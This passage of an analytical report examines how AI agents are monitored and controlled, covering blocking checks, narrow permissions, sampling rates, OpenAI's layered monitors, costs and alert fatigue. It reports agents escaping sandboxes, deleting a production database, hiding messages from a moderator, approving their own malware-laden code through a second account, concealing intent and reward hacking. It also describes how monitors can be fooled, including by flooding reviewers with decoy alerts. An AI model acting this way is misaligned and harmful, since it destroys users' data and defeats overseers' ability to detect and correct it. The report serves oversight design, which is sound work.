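An automatic stop can prevent harm when preparation for that harm triggers the alert. In July, the agents reached the internet three days before they broke into Hugging Face. A stop during those three days would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI's replay suggests that its newer monitors would have raised an alert in time. For this purpose, P starts with the first suspicious step, which may come long before the damage.

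Preparation can be hard to recognize, however. In the PocketOS case, one possible warning was that the agent read a file containing a token. Elastic found that coding agents routinely read such files, so a company that paused its agents at every such read would get little work out of them.

### Checking actions before they happen

A blocking check removes the race, because an action it flags as harmful never starts, however little time it would have taken. P, D and R no longer matter for that action. The check's value depends instead on how often it catches harmful actions, how often it stops harmless ones and how long it delays the agent.

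Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and a monitor takes 2 seconds to check each one. The checks add 6 minutes and 40 seconds to the session. Even if the monitor wrongly stops only 1 percent of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, about 87 percent of harmless sessions of this length will have at least one wrong stop.

The company could instead check only the five calls in the session that delete data, send it outside or change permissions. The delay would drop to 10 seconds, and the check would wrongly stop only about 5 percent of harmless sessions. But it would miss any harm in the other 195 calls, so someone has to decide beforehand which kinds of action are dangerous.

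Companies use slower monitors only after an agent has acted, partly because checking actions beforehand would cause long delays. OpenAI's March monitor could take 30 minutes to review an interaction, but reducing that delay could eventually allow it to check actions before they happen, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A 30-minute wait before each of 200 tool calls would add 100 hours to a session.

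A person can also do the check. OpenAI advises its customers to keep human approval for consequential actions, and Railway's own agent prepares destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect. People are slower than software, so human approval makes most sense for rare actions with large consequences.

### Limits that need no detection

A missing permission stops an action without anyone having to recognize it as harmful. Railway offers tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace (a team's shared area), or a single project and even one environment within it, such as the test version of a product. The PocketOS agent found a token for the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. A token for a single environment could not have deleted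 a database outside that environment, even if the agent had decided the database needed to be deleted.

Written rules did not stop the agent. Crane reports that when asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent listed the specific safety rules it had violated. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, an access token with narrow permissions limits what the agent can do even if the model ignores every instruction.

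Network limits work similarly. Since July, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models. It has also designed its network controls so that breaking into a single program or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

Such limits cause work to be lost or delayed because they block harmless uses along with harmful ones. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model were still on hold. Complete isolation is possible, but Schwartau objects that it defeats the purpose of having a network. It would also largely defeat the purpose of an agent whose job is to read web pages or answer email.

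Delaying the point at which an action becomes final can also give people time to stop it. Railway already gave people who deleted data through its website 48 hours to change their minds. After the PocketOS deletion, it extended this delay to its API. The agent's request would now take effect after 48 hours, so P would rise from 9 seconds to 48 hours. With D = 15 minutes, PocketOS would have 47 hours and 45 minutes to respond.

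Detection is useful again here, because the delay protects only a customer who notices the deletion in time. Schwartau's 64-hour weekend would still outlast a two-day delay. If an agent deleted a database at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion would become final on Sunday afternoon, before anyone looked on Monday morning. The method also works only for actions that a host can postpone or reverse, so it would not help if an agent had already sent a file to a stranger.

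### What detection adds to prevention

Preventive controls block only the routes that somebody thought of. Railway had protected deletions on its website, but the agent used an API that Railway had designed for trusted scripts. OpenAI's evaluation agents got out through the service for installing software. After the company spent weeks strengthening its isolation, another model still found a route through DNS, which the monitors caught.

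Schwartau expected failures of this kind. He would not assume that P was above zero, because systems can have unknown flaws, badly configured defenses and connections that administrators don't know about. He concluded that companies should measure and improve detection and reaction before choosing protective products. For AI agents, that order seems wrong where the harm happens in seconds and issuing a narrower token takes almost no effort. It is more convincing for long-running agents with broad access, because nobody can list their possible mistakes in advance.

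Detection also shows what to fix. Railway changed its API within days of the PocketOS deletion, and OpenAI rebuilt much of its research network after the Hugging Face incident. Both discoveries came too late to prevent the original harm, but the repairs can prevent it from happening again. A company can learn from a breach even if it finds it months later, as long as its records are detailed enough to show which route the agent took.

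Victims can benefit too, if the company that discovers the harm tells them. They can replace stolen passwords, warn their own customers or check their systems for further damage. Two people familiar with the DseWiki matter told Reuters that OpenAI had learned of it weeks before the September report and kept it secret. OpenAI replied that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said the company had not contacted him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. A faster monitor would not have helped him unless OpenAI had also decided to contact him.

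### Does being watched restrain an agent?

If an agent avoids doing harm because it knows it is being watched, monitoring prevents that harm even when D and R are long. Security specialists have long counted deterrence as prevention. The PSTF, a group that worked on network security for a US government advisory committee, used a 1997 model that defined prevention as measures taken "to preclude or deter an intrusion".

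An employee who knows that the company logs every file transfer has reasons to behave, such as keeping their job and avoiding prosecution. It's unclear what would give an AI agent similar reasons. Its developer can retrain it or shut it down, but this restrains the agent only if the model takes such consequences into account when choosing an action. The PocketOS agent could recite the rules it had broken, so knowing them had not stopped it. Monitoring may still deter people who would misuse agents, since they can lose their accounts or go to prison.

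OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) comes close to addressing this question. It describes models that exploited loopholes in their tasks, and a second AI model that could detect this by reading their chain of thought. When the researchers penalized the models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehavior continued and the models hid their intent. The experiment tested punishing a model during training for thoughts that a monitor flags, so it doesn't show how a model behaves when it is merely told about the monitor. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company has designed its training to minimize the chance that models learn to hide their intentions this way.

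The messages on DseWiki also suggest concealment. Agents that noticed the moderator's deletions made backup copies, and some discussed how to avoid detection. But an agent that stayed away because it noticed the moderator would have left no message, so the wiki can't show how many did.

To test whether monitoring deters harm, researchers could give the same model the same tasks many times and tell it in a random half of the runs that a monitor is reading its work. Fewer harmful actions in those runs would be evidence of deterrence. They would also mean that the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching, which is a concern because few monitors cover everything an agent does.

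## What do more data and wider screening add, and what do they cost to run?

A company that wants to catch more harm can examine more of its agents' sessions, record more about each one, or link sessions together. Each method reveals different harms, and their costs vary widely. Storing text is cheap, but using a strong AI model to read all of it can cost about as much as running the agents.

### Which harms each kind of data reveals

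Examining more sessions reveals harm where nobody was looking. OpenAI's monitors missed the Hugging Face break-in because they did not run on the evaluation, and Anthropic had a similar gap. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

After disclosing its models' three break-ins in July, Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something off limits. It did find various faulty sandbox settings that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. The wider search therefore let Anthropic find weaknesses to repair before they caused serious harm.

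Both companies have since widened their monitoring. Anthropic extended it to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. By November, OpenAI monitored its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Coverage can still fall short of what a company intends. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a very large set of conversations that went unscreened.

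Recording more about each session helps detect harm that looks like ordinary work. If a coding agent changes a test, it may be fixing a bad test or cheating to make its own faulty program pass. In OpenAI's 2025 work on reading the chain of thought, models often openly stated their plans to cheat, sometimes in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI considered it impractical to have a person check the work itself instead when it ran to 10,000 lines of complex code.

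Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, are another source of evidence. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks, meaning it earns a reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, built detectors for this signal. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a firm renting a closed model generally has to trust the provider to run this check.

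Linking sessions or accounts reveals harm that no single session or account would show. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security parts of that report, describes an agent that tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The agent proposed a change that fixed a real bug but also contained a hidden program for installing malware. It then used a second account to approve its own change. Someone who looked only at the second account might have seen a routine approval, but the deception is obvious to anyone who knows that both accounts have the same owner.

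Monitors may also need to link the steps of a single long task. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed, which occurred during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full course of a task, before it restored limited access. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also tracks how often its monitors flag a model from one training step to the next, which can show that unwanted behavior is emerging.

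Links can also make weak evidence useful. Suppose a failed login occurs in 5 percent of harmless sessions. In a week with 10,000 harmless sessions, an alert on every session with a failed login would produce 500 false alarms. Now suppose the company can sort these sessions into 1,000 groups of ten that worked on the same task, and it raises an alert only if at least five sessions in a group have a failed login. If the failures are independent, it can expect about one false alarm every 16 weeks. Ten agents that jointly try to break into a server would still set it off. (So would a broken login server, since the failures would then have a common cause.)

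It is hard to know which sessions to link. Ten thousand sessions form almost 50 million pairs, so a company has to look for shared features, such as the same account or outside address. It also has to keep old sessions long enough to compare them with new ones, which conflicts with promises to delete data quickly.

### How much a sample can catch

A company that can't afford to examine every session can examine a random sample. Let s be the share of sessions it examines and r the monitor's recall. The monitor catches a particular incident only if the sample includes it and the monitor then flags it, so the chance is s × r. The chance of missing it is 1 − sr, and the chance of missing all of n similar incidents is (1 − sr)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

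1 − (1 − sr)^n

The table applies this formula to three sampling rates, assuming perfect recall.

| Share examined | Chance of catching a single incident | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | Incidents needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 347 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 1 |

If a company samples 0.2 percent of its agents' activity, it would need 347 similar incidents for an even chance of noticing any of them. If its review catches only 90 percent of the incidents in the sample, it would need 385. A small sample can therefore show that agents often cut corners, but it is almost useless for detecting a rare disaster such as the deletion of a database.

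ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic runs two monitors over its internal traffic at various sampling rates. One important stream consists of outputs with extended reasoning from common agent programs. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 examines every output in that stream, so the chance of catching an incident there equals the monitor's recall.

Sampling also delays detection. With a sampling rate of s and recall of r, an average of 1/(sr) incidents happen up to and including the first one the monitor catches. At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent and perfect recall, that is 500 incidents. If one happens each day, the company will wait an average of 500 days for the first detection, even if the monitor reads each sampled session within a minute.

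What counts as one incident depends on what the company samples. Suppose an agent takes 347 harmful steps in a single session. If the company samples whole sessions at random, the session counts once and the chance of catching it is 0.2 percent. If it samples individual model outputs, each step counts separately and the chance of catching at least one rises to about one half. But the monitor may then see one step without the others. A command to compress a folder, for example, looks harmless if the monitor can't see that the agent later sent the folder to a stranger. Sampling by output can therefore raise n but lower r.

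Finding no harm in a small sample of sessions doesn't rule out harm in many others. Suppose a company examines 200 of its 100,000 sessions (0.2 percent) and finds no harm. Even if its review catches every harmful session in the sample, this result is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with harm in up to about 1.5 percent of all sessions, or about 1,500.

A high average rate can also hide low coverage of one type of session. If a company examines all of its 90,000 coding sessions but only 0.2 percent of its 10,000 evaluation sessions, its overall coverage is about 90 percent, but its chance of catching a single incident in an evaluation is only 0.2 percent. Examining the coding sessions cannot make up for this, because models may behave differently in the two settings. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often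 in real use than in comparable tests.

Targeted sampling can catch more harmful sessions than random sampling. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a method that combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. If such a method made harmful sessions 50 times as likely to enter a 0.2 percent sample, the monitor would examine 10 percent of them, and a company would need 7 incidents instead of 347 for an even chance of examining at least one. A classifier trained on known harms may miss new ones, so some of the sample should stay random.

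### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI runs a cheap check on most traffic and expensive checks on a small part of it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system, which has four layers numbered 0 to 3. The table shows each layer's inputs and outputs and is based mainly on NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026).

| Layer | Input | Output | Relative expense |
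|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flagged activity, plus a random 5% of the rest | Lowest |
| 1: reviewing model | The recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious cases | Higher, because a model reads text |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's history and the purpose of its task | A reconstruction of events, and for some workloads an alert | Higher again, because an agent works in several steps |
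| 3: automated investigation | The case, network logs, other system data and past incidents | A decision on whether to alert a person | Highest, and only for sensitive workloads |

An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations. OpenAI has tuned its probes to catch as many possible problems as they can, even if that means many false alarms. A false alarm takes little effort to handle at this stage because another program does the next check. But if a probe misses something, later checks will probably never examine it.

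The random 5 percent is meant to reduce that risk. OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can recognize unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and harm that no probe flags can reach the reviewing model only through the random sample. If that model has a recall of 90 percent, each such incident has a 4.5 percent chance of being sampled and flagged, and OpenAI would need 16 similar incidents for an even chance of at least one flag. The sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover that the probes have a blind spot, but it is unlikely to stop a single attack that they miss.

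Reinforcement learning for the most advanced models and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. OpenAI pays more to monitor these workloads because the reviewing model has to read everything.

The reviewing model gets the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. In the two workloads that skip the probes, the review starts at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space in its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

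If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent can read transcripts from before such summaries and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI has separate agents for security problems, such as sandbox escapes, and for alignment problems, meaning behavior that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. For sensitive workloads, the last layer compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation. This would reveal, for example, that an agent had made a large upload after writing that it had only read local files.

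To illustrate how much compute the layers save, suppose that 10,000 sessions go through the probes and that the reviewing model uses one unit of compute each time it reads a session.

- The probes flag 300 sessions. The random 5 percent of the other 9,700 adds 485, so the reviewing model reads 785 sessions, at a cost of 785 units.
- It flags 40 of them. If each investigation costs 20 units, the investigations cost 800.

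The total is 1,585 units, plus a small amount for the probes. Reading all 10,000 sessions would take 10,000 units before any investigation began, and sending the investigating agent into every session would take 200,000. The random sample, which protects against blind spots, accounts for more than half of what the reviewing model reads.

Cheaper monitors also catch fewer cases. OpenAI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on two other versions, Terra and Luna. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI wrote the monitor's instructions for Sol. OpenAI's description gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more harm a monitor would catch with a given amount of computing.

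### What the computing costs

The computing needed for live screening has fallen quickly. In 2025, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, such as help with weapons. They added more than 20 percent to the computing needed to run the model. Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, added only about 1 percent by the company's own account. Part of the saving comes from running a light check on all traffic and heavier classifiers only on suspicious exchanges, as OpenAI also does. Both figures are for blocking dangerous answers. A monitor that has to judge whether an agent exceeded its authority over several hours of work may need much more computing.

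Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. For each token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter (a number in the network used to process that token), so a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations. A simple probe multiplies each of, say, 10,000 activation values by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which takes about 20,000 operations. A thousand such probes would add only 0.01 percent to the model's computation. The actual overhead is somewhat higher because software also has to move the activations to the probe, and more elaborate probes do more arithmetic.

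A reviewing model has to process the text again from the start. A rough formula for its cost, as a share of the cost of running the agents, is:

added cost = s × k × c

Here, s is the share of sessions examined, k is how many times the monitor reads each piece of text, and c is the monitor's cost per token relative to the agent's. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month running agents. If a monitor reads every session once and costs as much per token as the agent, it would add $100,000 a month. A model that costs a tenth as much would add $10,000. If probes passed only 8 percent of sessions to this cheaper model, it would add $800. These are upper estimates because a monitor mostly reads text, which usually costs less than writing it.

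Frequent checks can greatly increase k. Suppose an agent works for 20 turns of equal length, and the monitor reads the whole conversation so far at the end of each one. It reads the first turn 20 times, the second 19 times and so on, which adds up to 10.5 times the length of the session. The cheaper model would then cost $105,000 a month instead of $10,000. A monitor can avoid most of this extra cost by reading only recent text or by reusing its earlier computation. However, the recent text may not include the beginning of a plan when the agent carries out the end.

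### What it costs to store full traces

Storage is a much smaller expense, as long as a company keeps each piece of text only once. The following estimate is based on an assumed 10,000 sessions a week, 200 tool calls per session and 1,500 tokens of new text per call, including the model's reasoning and the tool's result. Text is counted at four bytes per token, uncompressed, and metadata at 500 bytes per call. For activations, the company is assumed to keep 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, from only one of the model's many layers. The monthly price is for storing a full year of records at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte.

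| What the company keeps | Per session | Per year | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.1 megabytes | 52 gigabytes | About $1 |
| Full text, each piece once | 1.2 megabytes | 624 gigabytes | About $12 |
| Every complete request to the model | 121 megabytes | 63 terabytes | About $1,250 |
| Activations from one layer | 6 gigabytes | 3,120 terabytes | About $62,000 |

Storing complete requests takes about 100 times as much space as storing the text once, because every request repeats the conversation so far. By the 200th call, the log contains 200 copies of the user's first instruction. In practice the difference would be smaller, since agents shorten their context when it fills up and compression removes much of the repetition. A company can avoid the repetition by storing only what is new in each request.

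A company that runs probes while the model is working doesn't have to store the activations. It can compute a score for each token, keep the score and discard the activations. But it then can't apply a better probe to old sessions without running the model on the stored text again.

Companies may also have to pay to make the records searchable for investigators, since security products that index logs often charge by the amount of data they take in. At an assumed $2 per gigabyte, full text would cost $24 a week and complete requests about $2,400. These sums are small next to the cost of having a model read everything or paying people to review the alerts. For most companies, then, the price of disk space is a weak reason to leave the text of a session out of the record, and the privacy of the people whose data it contains is a much better one.

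### When more data makes a monitor miss more

Extra data can also make a monitor worse. In September, Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness for its models' break-ins to real systems during cyber evaluations, after first describing the cases as closer to an operational failure. Some of the evidence came from a monitor that flagged 1 percent of actions when it read the model's chain of thought and about 50 percent when it did not, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

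noze describes the monitor as persuaded by the model, which fits what Anthropic had found by August. The models began with the information that their surroundings were simulated. When they later found signs of a real internet connection, they may have interpreted them in a way that let them keep this belief. A monitor that reads a confident argument that the target is fake may accept it. Without the argument, it has only a series of commands that attack a computer system.

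The same false belief probably lay behind many of the actions, so a monitor that accepted it once would tend to accept it again. If the monitor's mistakes were independent, flagging 1 percent of actions would be less of a problem. It would then have a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one action in an attack with 100, and one flag may be enough to alert somebody.

Despite this result, the chain of thought can help monitors detect misbehavior. OpenAI's 2025 models were exposed because they wrote there that they intended to cheat. A model won't write this if its reasoning has led it to conclude that its actions are allowed. The two findings concern different kinds of misbehavior, and a company can't know in advance which kind it will face.

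It could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raise an alert if either reading finds a problem. This would double the cost of reading and could double the false alarms. If each reading wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sessions, the two together flag up to 2 percent. The reading without the reasoning might flag more than 1 percent, because harmless actions can look suspicious without the explanation for them. The 50 percent figure comes from real attacks and doesn't measure how often the same monitor would flag harmless sessions.

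More monitoring during training also raises the risk that penalized models learn to hide their intent, as they did in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging models to evade it. Such precautions can fail. Anthropic found this spring that errors in its software had caused some training runs to reward or penalize the chain of thought. OpenAI also reports that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals, so the same recorded text may be less informative about a newer model than about an older one.

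## How many alerts can people review?

Someone has to decide whether each alert concerns a real problem. When harm is rare, nearly all alerts are false, and a monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand can keep dozens of reviewers busy. AI companies therefore run more automatic checks before an alert reaches a reviewer, and for some kinds of agent activity they don't page anyone.

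### Why most alerts are false

People often commit the base-rate fallacy by judging a test on its accuracy and ignoring the rarity of what it tests for. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains this with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, or 1 percent. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

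Axelsson applied this to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network with 100,000 logged events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both intrusions but wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, the security officer receives about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. The share of intrusions it catches has much less effect on how many alarms are real. At that same false alarm rate, 58 percent of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70 percent of intrusions.

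The numbers are worse for a company that runs many AI agents. Suppose its agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The monitor's precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In this formula, p is the share of sessions that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. The monitor flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9 percent. At 10 minutes per alert, reviewers need about 168 hours to read one day's alerts. If each reviewer reads for six hours a day, the company needs about 28 reviewers on duty every day.

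Perfect recall would raise precision to only 1 percent. Halving the false positive rate would raise precision to 1.8 percent and save 83 hours of reading a day. Half of the alerts would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about 9 in a million harmless sessions.

A company can't show that its monitor works by pointing out that unflagged sessions are rarely harmful, because harmful sessions are rare anyway. In the same example, only one of the roughly 999,000 unflagged sessions is harmful, but a monitor that never flagged anything would still be right about 99.999 percent of all sessions.

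### How long one alert takes

In 10 minutes, a reviewer can read about 1 percent of a session like those in the previous section's storage estimate, so they have to rely on the monitor to pick out the right passages. Each of those sessions has 200 tool calls with 1,500 tokens of new text each, which is 300,000 tokens or roughly 225,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading a whole session would take more than 15 hours.

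Those passages may not be enough to show what the agent was trying to do. An OpenAI model that can work for days or weeks spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so it could submit its code to a public project on GitHub. A reviewer who saw only a few minutes of that hour might have mistaken it for ordinary troubleshooting.

Reviewing some alerts also requires knowledge of the agent's field. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. If a monitor flags an agent's decision, the reviewer has to tell a defensible judgment from a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. If each alert in the example took an hour to review, a day's alerts would take about 1,000 hours.

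### Adding a second automatic check

A company can give reviewers less to read by having a second monitor check everything the first one flags. Suppose the second monitor has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. On average, it passes on 8.55 of the 9 real alerts and 20 of the 1,000 false ones. Reviewers now receive about 29 alerts a day, which take less than five hours to read, and about 30 percent of them are real. However, overall recall falls from 90 percent to 85.5 percent (0.90 × 0.95).

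The result is this good because the calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. But two monitors built on the same model may flag the same harmless sessions. The last row of the table assumes that half of the first monitor's false alerts are for sessions that the second monitor will always flag too.

| | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Reading time | Precision | Overall recall |
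|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 9 | 1,000 | 168 hours | 0.9% | 90% |
| Second check, independent errors | 8.55 | 20 | 5 hours | 30% | 85.5% |
| Second check, half of the false alerts deceive both | 8.55 | 510 | 86 hours | 1.6% | 85.5% |

If the two checks share some of their errors, the second one saves about half of the reading instead of 97 percent. A company therefore gains more from a second monitor that works differently, such as one that examines network logs instead of the transcript, than from having the same model read the same text again.

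Another approach is to wait before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research article, proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. In the example, suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and an account reaches a reviewer only after its second flag in a day. If false alarms are independent, only four or five harmless accounts a day would reach a reviewer, instead of about 1,000. But the company would nearly always miss an account with a single harmful session, and it would learn later about accounts with several. Waiting suits slow misuse that leaves repeated signs, but it would be useless against an agent that deletes a database in one request.

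### When the agents are unreliable

Agents that work badly cause repeated alerts even when the monitor makes no mistakes, because it reports the same fault each time it occurs. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) measures how many alerts this can cause.

They built an agent system for a financial auditing task and ran it 220 times on invented company documents. In 100 of the runs, they planted an error, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. The system had two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the part that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

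The monitors produced 10,453 findings, almost 48 per run. One monitor produced 10,057 of these because the system kept looking for invoice fields in documents that were not invoices. Fixed rules sorted the findings by severity and sent only 243 to people. At 10 minutes per finding, people would spend about 40 hours on review instead of 1,742.

However, 220 of those 243 findings had nothing to do with the agents. The test software had counted hidden files created by macOS as documents, so every run seemed to have lost half of its files. The other 23 findings were about the agents' varying behavior. The findings didn't help to find the planted errors either. When Boston and colleagues compared runs with and without an error for the same companies, the monitors' findings were indistinguishable.

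The experiment used one deliberately immature system and no language-model monitors, so its numbers don't carry over to a working product. But it shows that severity rules alone may not save reviewers much work, since nine tenths of the alerts judged critical had the same trivial cause. Grouping alerts by cause would have reduced the 220 alerts to a single item and cut the reading time to about four hours.

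Grouping alerts also carries a risk, because reviewers who learn that "missing document" alerts come from a counting error may start closing them all unread, including one about a document that an agent really lost. It is safer to fix the counting error first and then see which alerts remain.

### What the laboratories disclose

In March 2026, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from its monitor for internal coding agents. They came from tens of millions of sessions over five months, and many resulted from deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, which would take a little over an hour to review at 10 minutes each. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised such an alert in one of every 20,000 sessions, compared with one in 1,000 in the example above.

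A very large company can have few enough alerts for people to review. The number of alerts is a poor measure of how much harm the monitor found, because a monitor that misses most harmful sessions also produces few alerts.

By October, OpenAI had limited which alerts page staff because of false alarms, according to Diario TI. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at night. Other alerts wait for working hours, and alerts from internal Codex traffic don't page anyone.

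A week has 168 hours, of which 40 are normal working hours. If an alert comes at a random time and nobody sees it until the next working day begins, the average wait is about 15 hours. This may be a sensible choice for harm that develops slowly. It also means that a monitor that flags an agent within 15 minutes could have a response time 60 times as long as its detection time. (OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.)

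OpenAI's reviewers don't routinely review flagged cases from customers' agents, so a business customer that receives these alerts needs its own people to read them.

Anthropic has a second automatic stage like the one in the example. According to ai.rud.is, it filters out false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers who specialize in controlling AI systems. Reviewing them would take about eight hours at 10 minutes each, or more than one full-time researcher at an hour each. The figure comes from a report covering February to July, and Anthropic has since widened this monitoring, so the number may have grown.

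Sampling also keeps the number of alerts low. Anthropic examined 25 percent of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the same monitor examined all of that other traffic, it would produce about 500 times as many alerts from it. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2 percent.

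Having few alerts can also mean that no monitor was running. In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the company was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

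Even when a monitor raises an alert, a person may read it late. METR found that human review at Anthropic ran days behind. Such delays can arise whenever alerts come in faster than people can read them. If 1,009 alerts arrive each day and reviewers can handle 600, the backlog grows by 409 a day. After five days it reaches 2,045, and reviewers who read alerts in order will get to a new one more than three days after it arrives.

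Delays also occur when a team has enough reviewers for the average number of alerts, because alerts come in bursts. Suppose one reviewer needs an average of 10 minutes per alert. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait under standard queueing theory is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, and more than three hours at 95 percent. A company that wants a person to judge a critical alert within 30 minutes therefore has to either pay reviewers who are idle for much of their shift or have them review critical alerts first.

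### Do reviewers stop paying attention?

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously, which security specialists call alert fatigue. Axelsson expected this even when there were few enough alarms for a security officer to investigate every one, because after a long series of false alarms the officer would learn to ignore them all.

In 2000, Axelsson knew of no experiments on how people respond to false alarms from intrusion detection systems, so he relied on studies of operators who supervise machinery in places such as power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. These studies suggested that by the time half of a device's alarms are false, most operators have completely lost faith in it. He also cites burglars' wisdom from 1948 that the best time to attack a building with an electronic alarm is during normal operations, when the guards are used to false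 alarms and less likely to react.

Srikumar and Nguyen give more recent figures for security staff, reporting that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71 percent of staff in security operations centers, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks, experience burnout. They don't say who measured this or how. Even an accurate burnout figure wouldn't show how many real attacks tired analysts miss.

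The studies of plant operators apply only partly to reviewers of AI agents. In the example with two monitors, 70 percent of the alerts are still false, which is above the level at which those operators stopped trusting their alarms. Plant operators also usually find out soon whether an alarm was real, for example by seeing whether the pressure keeps rising. A reviewer who wrongly closes an alert about an agent may never find out, and so has less chance to learn from the mistake.

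On the other hand, reviewers at Anthropic read 50 trajectories a week, far fewer than thousands of alerts a day, and they are researchers with a professional interest in what they find. The length of the traces is probably a bigger problem for them than the number of alerts. After reading harmless debugging for 40 minutes, a reviewer may skim the next page and miss a harmful command.

Reviewers' attention matters as much as the monitors' quality, because overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. If reviewers recognize 95 percent of the real alerts they receive, the system in the example catches 81 percent of harmful sessions. If fatigue lowers the reviewers' rate to 60 percent, the system catches 51 percent, and even perfect monitors would raise that only to 60 percent.

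An agent trying to avoid detection could do many harmless things that look suspicious before doing a harmful one. Reviewers might then close the alert for the harmful action as quickly as the others. Grouping alerts by agent would help, since an agent that causes 30 alerts in a day deserves a closer look even if each alert seems harmless.

### Reading disturbing or private material

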